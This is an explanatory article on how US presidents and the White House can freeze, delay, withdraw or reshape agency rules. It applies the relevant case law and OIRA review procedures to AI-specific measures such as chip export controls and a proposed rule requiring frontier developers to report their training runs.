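# Who can pause or reshape AI rules: executive power over agency rulemaking

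## What is an AI-specific rule, and who has the legal power to make it?

In the United States, Congress passes statutes and federal agencies fill in the detail by issuing rules. A rule is a statement of general application, and one type, the legislative rule, binds the public with the force of law. People who want to influence policy tend to watch Congress, but *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* (Dudley, 2021) points out that specialist agencies in the executive branch develop most of the detail. These agencies answer to the president in varying degrees, so a president can stop, delay or redirect much regulation without a new act of Congress. Governors and European executives have comparable powers over their own officials. How far these powers reach depends first on who has the legal authority to make a given rule.

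An AI-specific rule explicitly singles out AI models, the companies that develop or use them, or the chips they run on. General law also applies to AI (a company that defrauds customers with a chatbot commits fraud), but lawmakers didn't have to decide anything about AI to write it. Much of the current debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which lawmakers usually define by training computation, cost or the developer's revenue.

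On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the definition is still the one Congress enacted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in a recent federal rule, for example, are AI chips.

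### Where the power comes from

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Article II vests the executive power in the president and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Presidents tend to stress the first of these clauses. In February 2025, President Trump relied on it in Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) to argue that executive officials "remain subject to the President's ongoing supervision and control". Critics of presidential control stress the duty of care, arguing that a president who must see that Congress's laws are carried out has no general power to set aside those he dislikes. Most disputes over executive control of rules are about how much weight to give each clause.

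An agency can make binding rules only if Congress has given it the power to do so. In the statute, Congress names an official or commission, describes the subject, and sets any limits, standards and deadlines it can agree on. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) gives agencies' expertise as perhaps the main reason for delegating, and Congress's ability to take the power back at any time as another. Critics usually object that regulators are less accountable to voters than members of Congress are, and may stray from what Congress intended.

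Congress can choose which official to give power over AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two frontier AI proposals that would let an official halt a dangerous system. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce, while the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

Export controls are an example of a delegation already in use. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress charged the Secretary of Commerce with running export controls on the president's behalf, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does the work. In November 2026, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power on American chips in third countries instead of buying the chips. An exporter now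 needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The 2018 Act may not reach that far. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau used to advise the opposite, reasoning that a company renting out computing power ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also lobbied for a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed one.

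The agency that issues a rule does not always write it. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security described its rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's lawyers took the phrase as a sign of a split inside the government. Commerce still had to issue the rule because Congress had not given the Treasury or the Council the power to do so.

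### Executive departments and independent agencies

Commerce is an executive department, like the Treasury or Homeland Security. The president appoints the secretary who runs it, with the Senate's consent, and may dismiss the secretary for any reason or none.

An independent agency is usually a commission whose members serve fixed, overlapping terms. Congress tried to give these agencies some independence from the White House, typically through for-cause protection, which allows members to be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. The two that come up most often in AI policy are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Federal Communications Commission. For decades, presidents also left such commissions out of central review, the White House's examination of draft rules.

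The commissions have lost much of that independence. In Executive Order 14215, President Trump told them to submit their significant rules to the White House before publication. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. In June 2026 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ended removal protection for members of the FTC, which put similar protections at other agencies in doubt. The two categories still differ in form, since a commission acts by vote and a secretary acts alone.

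### From draft to Code

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure, "notice and comment", for making, changing or repealing a binding rule. ATF's *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a one-page guide from the federal firearms regulator, breaks the process into ten steps. With the dates that matter later added, a significant rule goes through roughly these stages:

1. Agency staff draft a text. Sometimes a statute obliges them to; sometimes a member of the public has petitioned for a rule. Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013) adds that an agency still gathering information may first publish an "advance notice" inviting the public to help shape the proposal.
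2. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office for central review, examines the draft.
3. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, citing its legal authority and setting out the terms or subject of the rule.
4. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days.
5. The agency reads the comments, revises the text if it sees reason to, and sends the final draft back to OIRA.
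6. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and its answers to the comments.
7. On the effective date, normally at least 30 days after publication, the rule becomes binding law.
8. On the compliance date, which may fall later, companies must actually have done what the rule requires.
9. The text takes its place in the Code of Federal Regulations, the standing collection of rules by subject, and stays there until an agency formally amends or removes it.

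An agency may keep a proposal that most commenters opposed, but the APA requires it to consider the relevant material they submitted. GSA, the federal government's property and purchasing agency, explains that agencies must also address this material in the final notice.

A rule can take effect before it is published. When BIS tightened its chip controls in December 2024, the new rules took effect on 2 December, appeared in the Federal Register on 5 December and set a compliance date of 31 December for certain items, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The dates matter legally because the stage a rule has reached largely determines what it takes to stop it. An agency can quietly drop an unpublished draft, but it must normally go through notice and comment again to repeal a rule already in effect.

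Some rules skip the early stages. The APA exempts guidance, internal management, grants and contracts, and military or foreign affairs functions. It also lets an agency go straight to a final rule where the full process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Congress can also write a different procedure into the authorising statute, and in the 2018 export control act it exempted the bureau's rules from notice and comment.

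So the bureau issued the November chip rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect first and is open to comment afterwards. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it was published and took effect three days later. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres already serving the restricted customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, and qualifying shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period. The main control is now in title 15, section 744.24 of the Code. In the same document, the bureau removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from January 2025. The text of that scheme had stayed in the Code for eighteen months after Commerce announced that it would not enforce it.

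Congress and the courts can still block a rule after an agency publishes it. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send their rules to Congress, which has a fast procedure for disapproving them. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on a rule. A court can set a rule aside under the APA if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure.

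### Six instruments that look alike in the news

News reports often use "AI rules" for any official text about AI. The term covers six kinds of legal instrument, and an executive's power to change a policy depends heavily on which kind contains it.

| Instrument | Who can make it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress with the president's signature, or over a veto; state legislatures in the same way with governors | Everyone within its terms, including agencies | The same legislature; courts, on constitutional grounds; for state law, also valid federal law | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
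| Legislative rule | An agency with delegated power | The public and the agency itself | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; courts | The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips |
| Guidance | Any agency, within its field | Nobody outside the government | The agency, usually without notice and comment | BIS's former advice on renting out computing power |
| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies and their staff | The same or a later president; Congress, if the matter is within its power; courts | Executive Order 14434 on "Super Intelligence" |
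| Procurement condition | Congress, the president or the purchasing agency | Companies that choose to sell to the government | Whoever set it, or Congress; courts | Executive Order 14319 on which AI agencies may buy |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's invitation | Nobody, unless a contract or other law gives it force | Any company that withdraws | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence |

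Lawyers fight most over the line between legislative rules and guidance. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that a valid legislative rule binds people and courts "to the same extent as a congressional statute". Guidance only tells the public how an agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion. Companies still plan around guidance. The cloud industry, for example, had relied on the bureau's old computing-services advice, which WilmerHale calls "widely cited".

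Executive orders are less like legislation than they look. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that Executive Order 14434 changes no statute, imposes no duties on private parties and has no penalty clause. The president posted in October that anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" is "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty, and only Congress can change the term's statutory definition. An order can impose duties on private companies if a statute gives the president that power. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers of the largest models. It was also easy to undo. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. His own June 2026 order on frontier models sets up a voluntary scheme. Lennett's *Trump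 Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that it expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

A procurement condition is a requirement the government sets for what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which limits what agencies may buy but leaves developers free to sell other products to everyone else. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* places it in a series of orders on AI policy. For a company that wants federal business, such a condition may differ little from a rule that binds all developers. Because the APA exempts contract matters, an agency can usually impose these terms without taking public comments under that Act.

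Voluntary commitments have even less legal force. On the day of the renaming order, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think such promises can shape what courts later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. The promises can also become more binding in practice. By early December the White House's "SI Force" had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The deadline does not turn the promise into a legislative rule, but a developer that misses it may still worry about its export licences and federal contracts,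 which the same government controls.

### Old statutes, new technology

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found several bills and drafts in circulation on 4 December and no consensus on what a final law should contain. Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier bills, each of which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Less contentious measures have also moved slowly. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that eleven bills from a bipartisan package had cleared the House Science Committee but none had reached the floor.

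Congress has legislated on narrower matters. The 2026 defence act includes provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push to add chip export limits to the next defence act. Several states have gone further. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI statutes that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

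Federal agencies therefore rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, and each covers frontier AI only partly. Export controls apply to chips and technology that go abroad or to foreign parties, but largely not to an American company training a model at home for its own use. The FTC can act against deceptive claims or unfair injury to consumers, but not against a dangerous model that nobody has misdescribed or sold yet. In December 2025 President Trump asked the commission for a policy statement on AI and "truthful outputs", but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* listed the statement as stalled in May 2026. The Defense Production Act requires a link to national defence, and a reporting duty under it does much less than a safety standard would.

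Relying on old statutes also shifts power from Congress to the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that the more precise a statute is, the less room an agency has to set its own policy. Statutes that never mention frontier models leave officials to decide whether their powers cover AI and how to use them. A president who can influence or replace those officials therefore has more say over those decisions.

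## How can a new president freeze rules, and when is a freeze unlawful?

A new president inherits rules that are still in draft, are waiting for publication, or have appeared in the Federal Register but have not yet taken effect. Outgoing officials tend to rush out as many rules as they can in their last weeks, and these are known as "midnight rules". The incoming president usually responds with a regulatory freeze, ordering agencies to stop issuing rules and to delay those not yet in effect. A freeze does not change any rule by itself. Agencies have to carry it out rule by rule, and whether they can skip notice and comment depends mostly on what stage each rule has reached.

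### The memorandum of 20 January 2025

Paragraph 1 of President Trump's latest freeze, published in the Federal Register as *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025), barred agencies from proposing or issuing any rule until it had been approved by an agency head he had appointed or designated after noon on the day he issued the freeze. Agency heads could delegate this review only to other people Trump had chosen, so officials left over from the Biden administration could not send out rules on their own authority. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office that includes OIRA, could exempt rules for emergencies and other urgent circumstances, including deadlines set by a statute or a court.

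Under paragraph 2, agencies had to immediately withdraw rules that they had sent to the Office of the Federal Register but that it had not yet published. The same exceptions applied.

Trump told agencies only to "consider" postponing published rules that had not yet taken effect. Under paragraph 3, the postponement would last 60 days, to 21 March 2025, while agencies reviewed questions of fact, law and policy. Agencies were also to consider inviting comments during the postponement and delaying the rule further if the review needed longer. Under paragraph 4, a rule that raised no substantial questions needed no further action, and agencies had to consult the OMB director about the rest. Under paragraph 5, agencies were still to follow existing executive orders on regulatory management.

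The definition of "rule" includes guidance, notices of inquiry and proposed rules, so an agency could not avoid the freeze by issuing its policy in a less formal document. But the freeze does not suspend rules already in effect.

OMB's acting director sent agencies more detailed instructions the same day in *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* (Vaeth, 2025). He asked them to withdraw every rule then under review at OIRA so that the new leadership could see it first. He gave annual inflation adjustments to civil penalties as a likely example of the exception for statutory deadlines. He wanted the reasons for each postponement to be "individualized to the regulation being postponed" and reminded agencies that the APA generally sets procedures for such changes. He also complained that the outgoing administration had "hastily published" an issue of the Federal Register on 19 January and dated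 it 21 January. It was too late to withdraw the rules in that issue, but agencies could still consider postponing their effective dates.

The practice goes back at least to Ronald Reagan. National Law Review's *Humane Society v. US Department of Agriculture* cites his freeze of 1981 and Bill Clinton's of 1993. George W. Bush ordered a similar review in 2001, and Covington's *Regulatory Freeze Memorandum* (2025) lists those of Barack Obama in 2009, Trump in 2017 and Joe Biden in 2021. Every change of party in the White House since 1981 has brought one. The wording has become more cautious. Reagan ordered agencies to postpone all final rules that were not yet in effect, while Trump in 2025 asked them to consider doing so, "consistent with applicable law". The change makes legal sense, because courts review what an agency did and why, and a president's instruction has been a poor justification.

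### Withdrawing a rule before publication

After an agency submits a finished rule, the Office of the Federal Register edits and processes it in confidence, then puts it on public inspection, normally one business day before publication. For decades, new administrations withdrew rules at either stage without asking for public comment. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules, has since distinguished between withdrawals before and after public inspection begins.

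The court first took up the question in a case about assessing damage to natural resources, which ELR's *Kennecott Utah Copper Corp. v. Department of the Interior* (1996) summarises. The Interior Department had submitted regulations for publication in 1993 and withdrawn them while the office was still processing them. Industry groups argued that the withdrawal was a repeal and required notice and comment. The court disagreed, holding that an agency does not make a rule merely by approving a draft internally, so there was nothing to repeal. Otherwise, an agency that had taken comments and settled on a text could never discard it without asking the public again.

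*Kennecott* left open what happens once the public can see the rule. That question reached the court through a rule against "soring", which means injuring a show horse's legs to give it a fashionable high step. The Department of Agriculture had held five public hearings and received more than 130,000 comments. The final rule went on public inspection on 19 January 2017, the day before Trump's first inauguration. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the freeze came on 20 January and the department withdrew the rule on 23 January, the day before it was due to be published.

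In *Humane Society of the United States v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held 2–1 that the department had unlawfully withdrawn an unpublished rule. The majority relied on the Federal Register Act of 1935, which makes a document valid against the general public once it is available for inspection. Publication comes later and mainly serves as evidence that the agency duly issued the text. The government wanted to enforce an unpublished rule against people who knew about it, but also to be free to withdraw that rule at will. The majority compared such a rule to Schrödinger's cat, both law and not law.

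Judge Neomi Rao dissented. She thought *Kennecott* had already made publication the cutoff, and called public inspection "a mere ministerial moment". The wording of *Kennecott* gives her reading some support, since the court described the text as a document "not yet published". But the court had no reason to consider public inspection, because the Interior Department's text never reached that stage.

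Although the challengers won the case, the Department of Agriculture withdrew the horse rule again in 2023, this time after notice and comment. The court had protected the public's right to be heard before a repeal, but the department could still repeal the rule afterward.

The D.C. Circuit confirmed this dividing line in July 2025, in *National Council of Agricultural Employers v. United States Department of Labor*. The Labor Department had sent a 722-page rule on visas for farm workers to the Office of the Federal Register on 11 January 2021, nine days before Biden took office, and asked for emergency publication. The office replied that it had a "relentless backlog". The department still announced a "final rule", held a telephone briefing and posted the text on its website. Biden's appointees withdrew the rule on inauguration day, before public inspection, and issued a different one in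 2022 from the same 2019 proposal.

The farm employers argued that the first rule became final when the department released it, which would have made the replacement unlawful without a new round of comments. The judges unanimously rejected this. The posted copy said that only the Federal Register version was official, and it left the effective date blank. The judges also wanted a clear test, and asked whether a tweet would be enough if any announcement could make a rule final. They left an exception for the rare rule that an agency has good cause to put into force immediately, with actual notice to the people it binds. The decision concerns withdrawal and does not change the older cases on delay.

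An outgoing administration that wants to protect a rule therefore has to get it through the office's queue, which it does not fully control. Paragraph 2 of the 2025 memorandum covers all unpublished rules, including final rules on public inspection, although the D.C. Circuit had held three years earlier in *Humane Society* that agencies cannot withdraw those without notice and comment. Vaeth still explained how to withdraw them, and added a footnote referring questions about the decision to OMB's lawyers. Other appeals courts do not have to follow the decision, but people challenging a federal rule can usually sue in Washington, where it is binding.

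### Delaying a rule after publication

Once a final rule is published, a new administration can no longer withdraw it quietly, so it usually tries to delay the date the rule takes effect. The leading case arose from Reagan's freeze. On 28 January 1981, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published amendments to its rules on industrial pollutants that enter public sewage works. They were to take effect on 13 March. Under Reagan's memorandum, EPA moved the date to 30 March, and nobody challenged that. Three days before the new date, EPA postponed the amendments indefinitely. The only reason it gave was a new executive order that required cost-benefit analysis of major rules.

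An environmental group sued and won in the Third Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1982). The judges reasoned that an effective date is an essential part of a rule, since a rule without one never requires anyone to do anything. If an agency could remove the date without notice and comment, it could in effect repeal any rule without the procedure the APA expressly requires for a repeal. The postponement also delayed the deadline for some electroplating plants, which had three years from the effective date of one amendment to meet their pollution standards.

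EPA's best defense was the APA's "good cause" exception, which lets agencies skip public comment, but the Third Circuit read it narrowly. An approaching effective date is not good cause if the agency could have both met the deadline and followed the procedure. EPA could have let the amendments take effect and asked the public whether to suspend them. It did something close to that in October 1981, when it set a date for the amendments and invited comments on a further delay. Those later comments did not cure the original mistake, because officials who have already acted are less open to persuasion. The court ordered EPA to reinstate the amendments as of 30 March 1981, and EPA did so in *Reinstatement of 1981 Amendments* (1982).

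That postponement was indefinite, but setting an end date probably wouldn't make a delay much safer in the D.C. Circuit, which has repeatedly treated an order delaying a rule's effective date as equivalent to amending or revoking the rule. In a 1981 case about emergency breathing devices for coal miners, the court classified a six-month deferral as a substantive rule because of its effect on the industry and the public.

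The Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, ruled on a freeze in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). The Energy Department had completed stricter efficiency standards for central air conditioners under Clinton, but they appeared in the Federal Register on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush took office. Under Bush's freeze, the department delayed the standards without taking comments, and it later replaced them with weaker ones. The court held the delay invalid because the department had no inherent power to suspend a finished rule and could not claim good cause for skipping comments when it had created the time pressure itself. The energy statute also barred the department from weakening a published standard.

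Section 705 of the APA does allow an agency to postpone a rule without taking comments. If the agency finds that "justice so requires", it may postpone the rule's effective date pending judicial review. The postponement has to relate to a lawsuit against the rule, so a new president's wish to rethink the policy is not enough. The agency must also act before the effective date. The Bureau of Land Management's rule on wasted natural gas took effect in January 2017, and that June the bureau tried to use section 705 to put off requirements due in 2018. In October a federal court in California held that the bureau had acted too late, because the section covers effective dates and not later compliance dates.

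The same year, EPA tried a different way to freeze its 2016 rule on methane leaks from oil and gas sites. The rule was already in effect, and companies had to complete their first leak surveys by 3 June 2017. On 5 June, EPA published a 90-day stay of the main requirements and backdated it to 2 June. It relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that permits a stay of up to three months while the agency reconsiders a rule. The section applies only if someone raises an objection that is central to the rule and that they could not practicably have raised during the comment period.

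In *Clean Air Council v. E. Scott Pruitt* (2017), the D.C. Circuit struck down the stay, again by two votes to one. The judges found that industry had been able to comment on all four of EPA's grounds. EPA also claimed an inherent power to pause a rule briefly while reconsidering it, but the judges, citing *Abraham*, said agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. EPA could still change the methane rule through notice and comment, but until it did, the rule bound both the agency and the industry.

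Judge Brown, in dissent, thought the court should not have heard the case. Courts normally review only final agency action, and she thought a temporary pause was not final because it forced nobody to do anything and the environmental groups could make their case during the reconsideration. The majority answered that this was like saying that incurring a debt has legal consequences but forgiving one does not. The majority's view seems stronger here, since the stay removed a legal duty from companies that had already reached their deadline.

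Bracewell's *DC Circuit Vacates EPA's Initial Stay of Methane Rule Requirements* (2017) told industry clients that the requirements were back in effect as of 3 July, though perhaps only until EPA finished a separate proposal for a two-year stay. The environmental groups had won about a month into a 90-day pause. Often nobody sues over such a short delay, as with EPA's first postponement in 1981, and a slower court may not rule before the delay ends. A 60-day freeze can therefore last its full term even if its legal basis is poor, but extending it is much riskier.

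### The 2024 proposal for reports from frontier developers

The January 2025 freeze covered one proposed rule aimed directly at frontier AI. The rule was meant to implement the reporting duty in Biden's October 2023 order for companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a mandatory survey in January 2024. On 11 September it proposed a permanent reporting system, with public comments due by 11 October.

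BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information to study whether American industry can support the national defence. The bureau pointed out in its Federal Register notice (2024) that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI. The government therefore needed to know who could build the most capable models, and whether they were reliable and secure against theft or sabotage. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons. Opponents could have argued that this stretched a law about industrial capacity into general AI oversight, but the rule never got far enough for a court to decide.

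The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed two reporting thresholds. The first would require a company or individual to report a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations. The second covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they use only part of a cluster's maximum speed.

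Anyone who crossed either threshold, or planned to within six months, would have to notify BIS every quarter. The bureau would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

- training activities, and how the company protected them physically and against cyberattack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and how they protected them
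- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous capabilities
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

If BIS found an answer incomplete, the developer would have 14 days to revise it. A developer with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal, it called the information vital for ensuring that these technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". But the proposed rule contained no such standards and gave the bureau no power to stop a training run. Under the rule, a developer could have reported an alarming test result and carried on.

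BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump took office. He revoked Biden's order the same day, which removed the instruction behind the proposal. The freeze also stopped BIS from finishing the rule without approval from the new leadership. The proposal never became binding, but it is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew it, as no withdrawal notice seems to have appeared.

This makes no difference to developers, because a proposal imposes no duties. It could matter a little to a later administration that wanted to revive the idea. The Labor Department's 2022 visa rule came from a three-year-old proposal, and the Defense Production Act is still law. But a final rule has to be a logical outgrowth of what the public could comment on. A record from 2024 would also be a poor guide to the frontier models of 2027 or later, so Commerce would probably do better to start again.

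### The reporting rule at four stages

Suppose BIS had continued with the reporting rule, and a president who opposed it took office on 20 January. What could the new president do that day?

The president can have a rule stopped while it is still an unpublished draft. BIS can shelve the draft, or withdraw it from OIRA, without notifying the public. Under *Kennecott*, BIS can also withdraw a finished rule without public notice while the Office of the Federal Register is still processing it. But once the final version goes on public inspection, perhaps only a day before publication, BIS would need to repeal the rule under D.C. Circuit law, not just send a withdrawal letter.

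The president has almost as much freedom at the proposed stage, where the real rule was in January 2025. BIS can publish a withdrawal notice or do nothing, and nobody has to report in the meantime. Supporters would have little to sue over, because Congress set no deadline for this rule that a court could enforce.

A freeze is harder if BIS has already published the final rule and it takes effect on, say, 10 February. The president can ask BIS to consider a 60-day postponement, but BIS still needs a lawful way to do it. It could propose a delay and take comments, but a 30-day comment period would end after the rule took effect. Good cause for skipping comments would be hard to show, since the only emergency would be the change of president. If a developer had already sued, section 705 would be the better choice, provided BIS acted before 10 February and could explain why justice required a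 pause. Even a successful 60-day delay would achieve very little, because it would end on 21 March, before the first quarterly notice was due on 15 April.

The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking sections. It instead requires publication and at least 30 days for comments, with a waiver for urgent, temporary measures. The most natural reading is that a regulation delaying another one needs comments too. But the cases on postponement interpreted the APA, so a developer or campaign group challenging the delay would have to persuade a court that the same reasoning applies under the Defense Production Act.

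Once the rule is in effect, the freeze does not apply to it, and section 705 is no longer available. The Defense Production Act has nothing like the Clean Air Act's three-month stay. The president can tell BIS on day one to start repealing the rule, but a repeal requires a proposal, comments and reasons that will hold up in court. Until that process ends, developers above the thresholds still have to file. BIS might announce that it would not enforce the duty, as it did with its worldwide chip export rule in the press release that GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) examines. It could also fail to send out its questions, although the rule would require it to. Developers would then have to send the government little more than a quarterly email.

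## What can White House review do to a rule before it is published?

A freeze lasts weeks or months. For the rest of a president's term, the main White House check on new rules is review by OIRA. The office circulates each significant draft within the government, asks for changes and may hold the draft for months. It cannot issue a rule itself, but agencies rarely publish a draft that it has not cleared. Until an agency publishes, outsiders have little to challenge in court.

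### From Reagan's order to Clinton's

Congress created OIRA in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, mainly to cut the number of forms the government asks people to fill in. Reagan expanded the office's role in February 1981 by signing Executive Order 12291, which told executive agencies to send their rules to OMB before publishing them and, where the law allowed, to regulate only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs. Agencies also had to write a full analysis of "major" rules, chiefly those with an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year. EPA cited this order when it postponed its rules on industrial pollutants.

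Bill Clinton replaced it in September 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still governs the process. He limited review to significant rules, set time limits and required OIRA to disclose more. He also softened the test by requiring only that benefits "justify" costs. Barack Obama reaffirmed the system in Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register, 2011), which asks agencies to consider qualitative as well as quantitative effects. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) points out that President Trump has kept Clinton's order but changed a great deal around it.

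Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, told Romer (2025) that the office has to "wear the black hat" and question how other people's rules would work.

### Which drafts go to OIRA

OIRA decides which drafts are significant. In April 2025 its acting administrator, Jeffrey Clark, set out the process for agencies new to it in memorandum M-25-24. According to Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, a draft is significant if it may do any of the following:

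- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector, jobs, competition, the environment, public health or safety, or state and local governments
- conflict with what another agency is doing or planning
- materially change the budget effects of grants, fees, loans or benefit programmes
- raise novel legal or policy issues

President Biden raised the dollar threshold to $200 million in April 2023. Trump revoked that change on his first day back in office, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, so the threshold is $100 million again. A draft that crosses it is "economically significant" and needs a much fuller analysis. A draft below it can still go to review under one of the other tests, and almost any binding rule on frontier AI would raise novel issues. Clark also told agencies that OIRA would read the novel-issues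 test in light of the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or political importance. An agency that wanted to regulate frontier models under a 1950 statute would probably have to answer that objection at OIRA long before the rule reached a court.

An agency cannot avoid review by issuing a policy as guidance, because the order also covers guidance documents and early notices. The order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, except those on importing or exporting non-defence goods. Export controls on chips therefore go to OIRA even though Congress exempted them from notice and comment. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) listed four drafts from BIS on 19 July, including one titled "Critical Technologies Controls". Commerce had withdrawn an AI export rule from OIRA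 review in March.

### Inside the review

An agency first sends its desk officer, the OIRA analyst who handles its rules, a list of planned actions and says which ones it considers significant. The desk officer has ten business days to respond or ask for more information. For a significant rule, the agency then submits a draft approved by its leadership, an analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives, and the record of any consultation the law requires.

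The desk officer sends the package to White House policy councils, lawyers and other interested departments, who check it against the statute, the evidence and the president's priorities. OIRA passes their comments to the agency, which revises or defends the text, and the exchange continues until no sufficiently senior official still objects. Clark requires agencies to discuss a draft only through OIRA while it is under review. Officials can take an unresolved dispute to the president, though Sally Katzen, who ran OIRA under Clinton, told Communications Daily that this was rare (*Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and 'Cumbersome'*, 2025).

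Anyone outside the government can ask OIRA for a meeting about a draft rule. OIRA officials listen and may ask questions, but they reveal nothing about the draft. OIRA later publishes the date, the attendees' names and any papers they handed over.

OIRA normally has 90 days to review a draft rule. The OMB director can extend the review once, by up to 30 days. The agency head can also request an extension, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes, and the order sets no limit on that extension. Under the order, an agency may publish the rule if the time runs out and OIRA has not returned the draft. Clark's memorandum omits this option, tells agencies to publish a significant rule only after OIRA has concluded its review, and acknowledges that some reviews take more than 90 days. An agency head could rely on the order and publish anyway, but would be defying an office that reviews all the agency's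 later rules on behalf of a president who can usually fire the agency head. People outside the government cannot enforce the time limit in court because the order gives them no enforceable rights.

Ballotpedia's counts, taken from OIRA's records, give the results of every review completed in 2024 and 2025:

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared without change | 24 | 23 |
| Cleared with changes | 486 | 325 |
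| Withdrawn by the agency | 16 | 86 |
| Returned to the agency | 0 | 0 |
| Ended because of a statutory or court deadline | 28 | 15 |
| Sent by mistake | none listed | 1 |
| Total | 554 | 450 |

Agencies withdrew 71 of the 86 drafts in January 2025, as the freeze required. From February to December, OIRA cleared 300 of 350 drafts (86 per cent) with changes, about the same share as in 2024.

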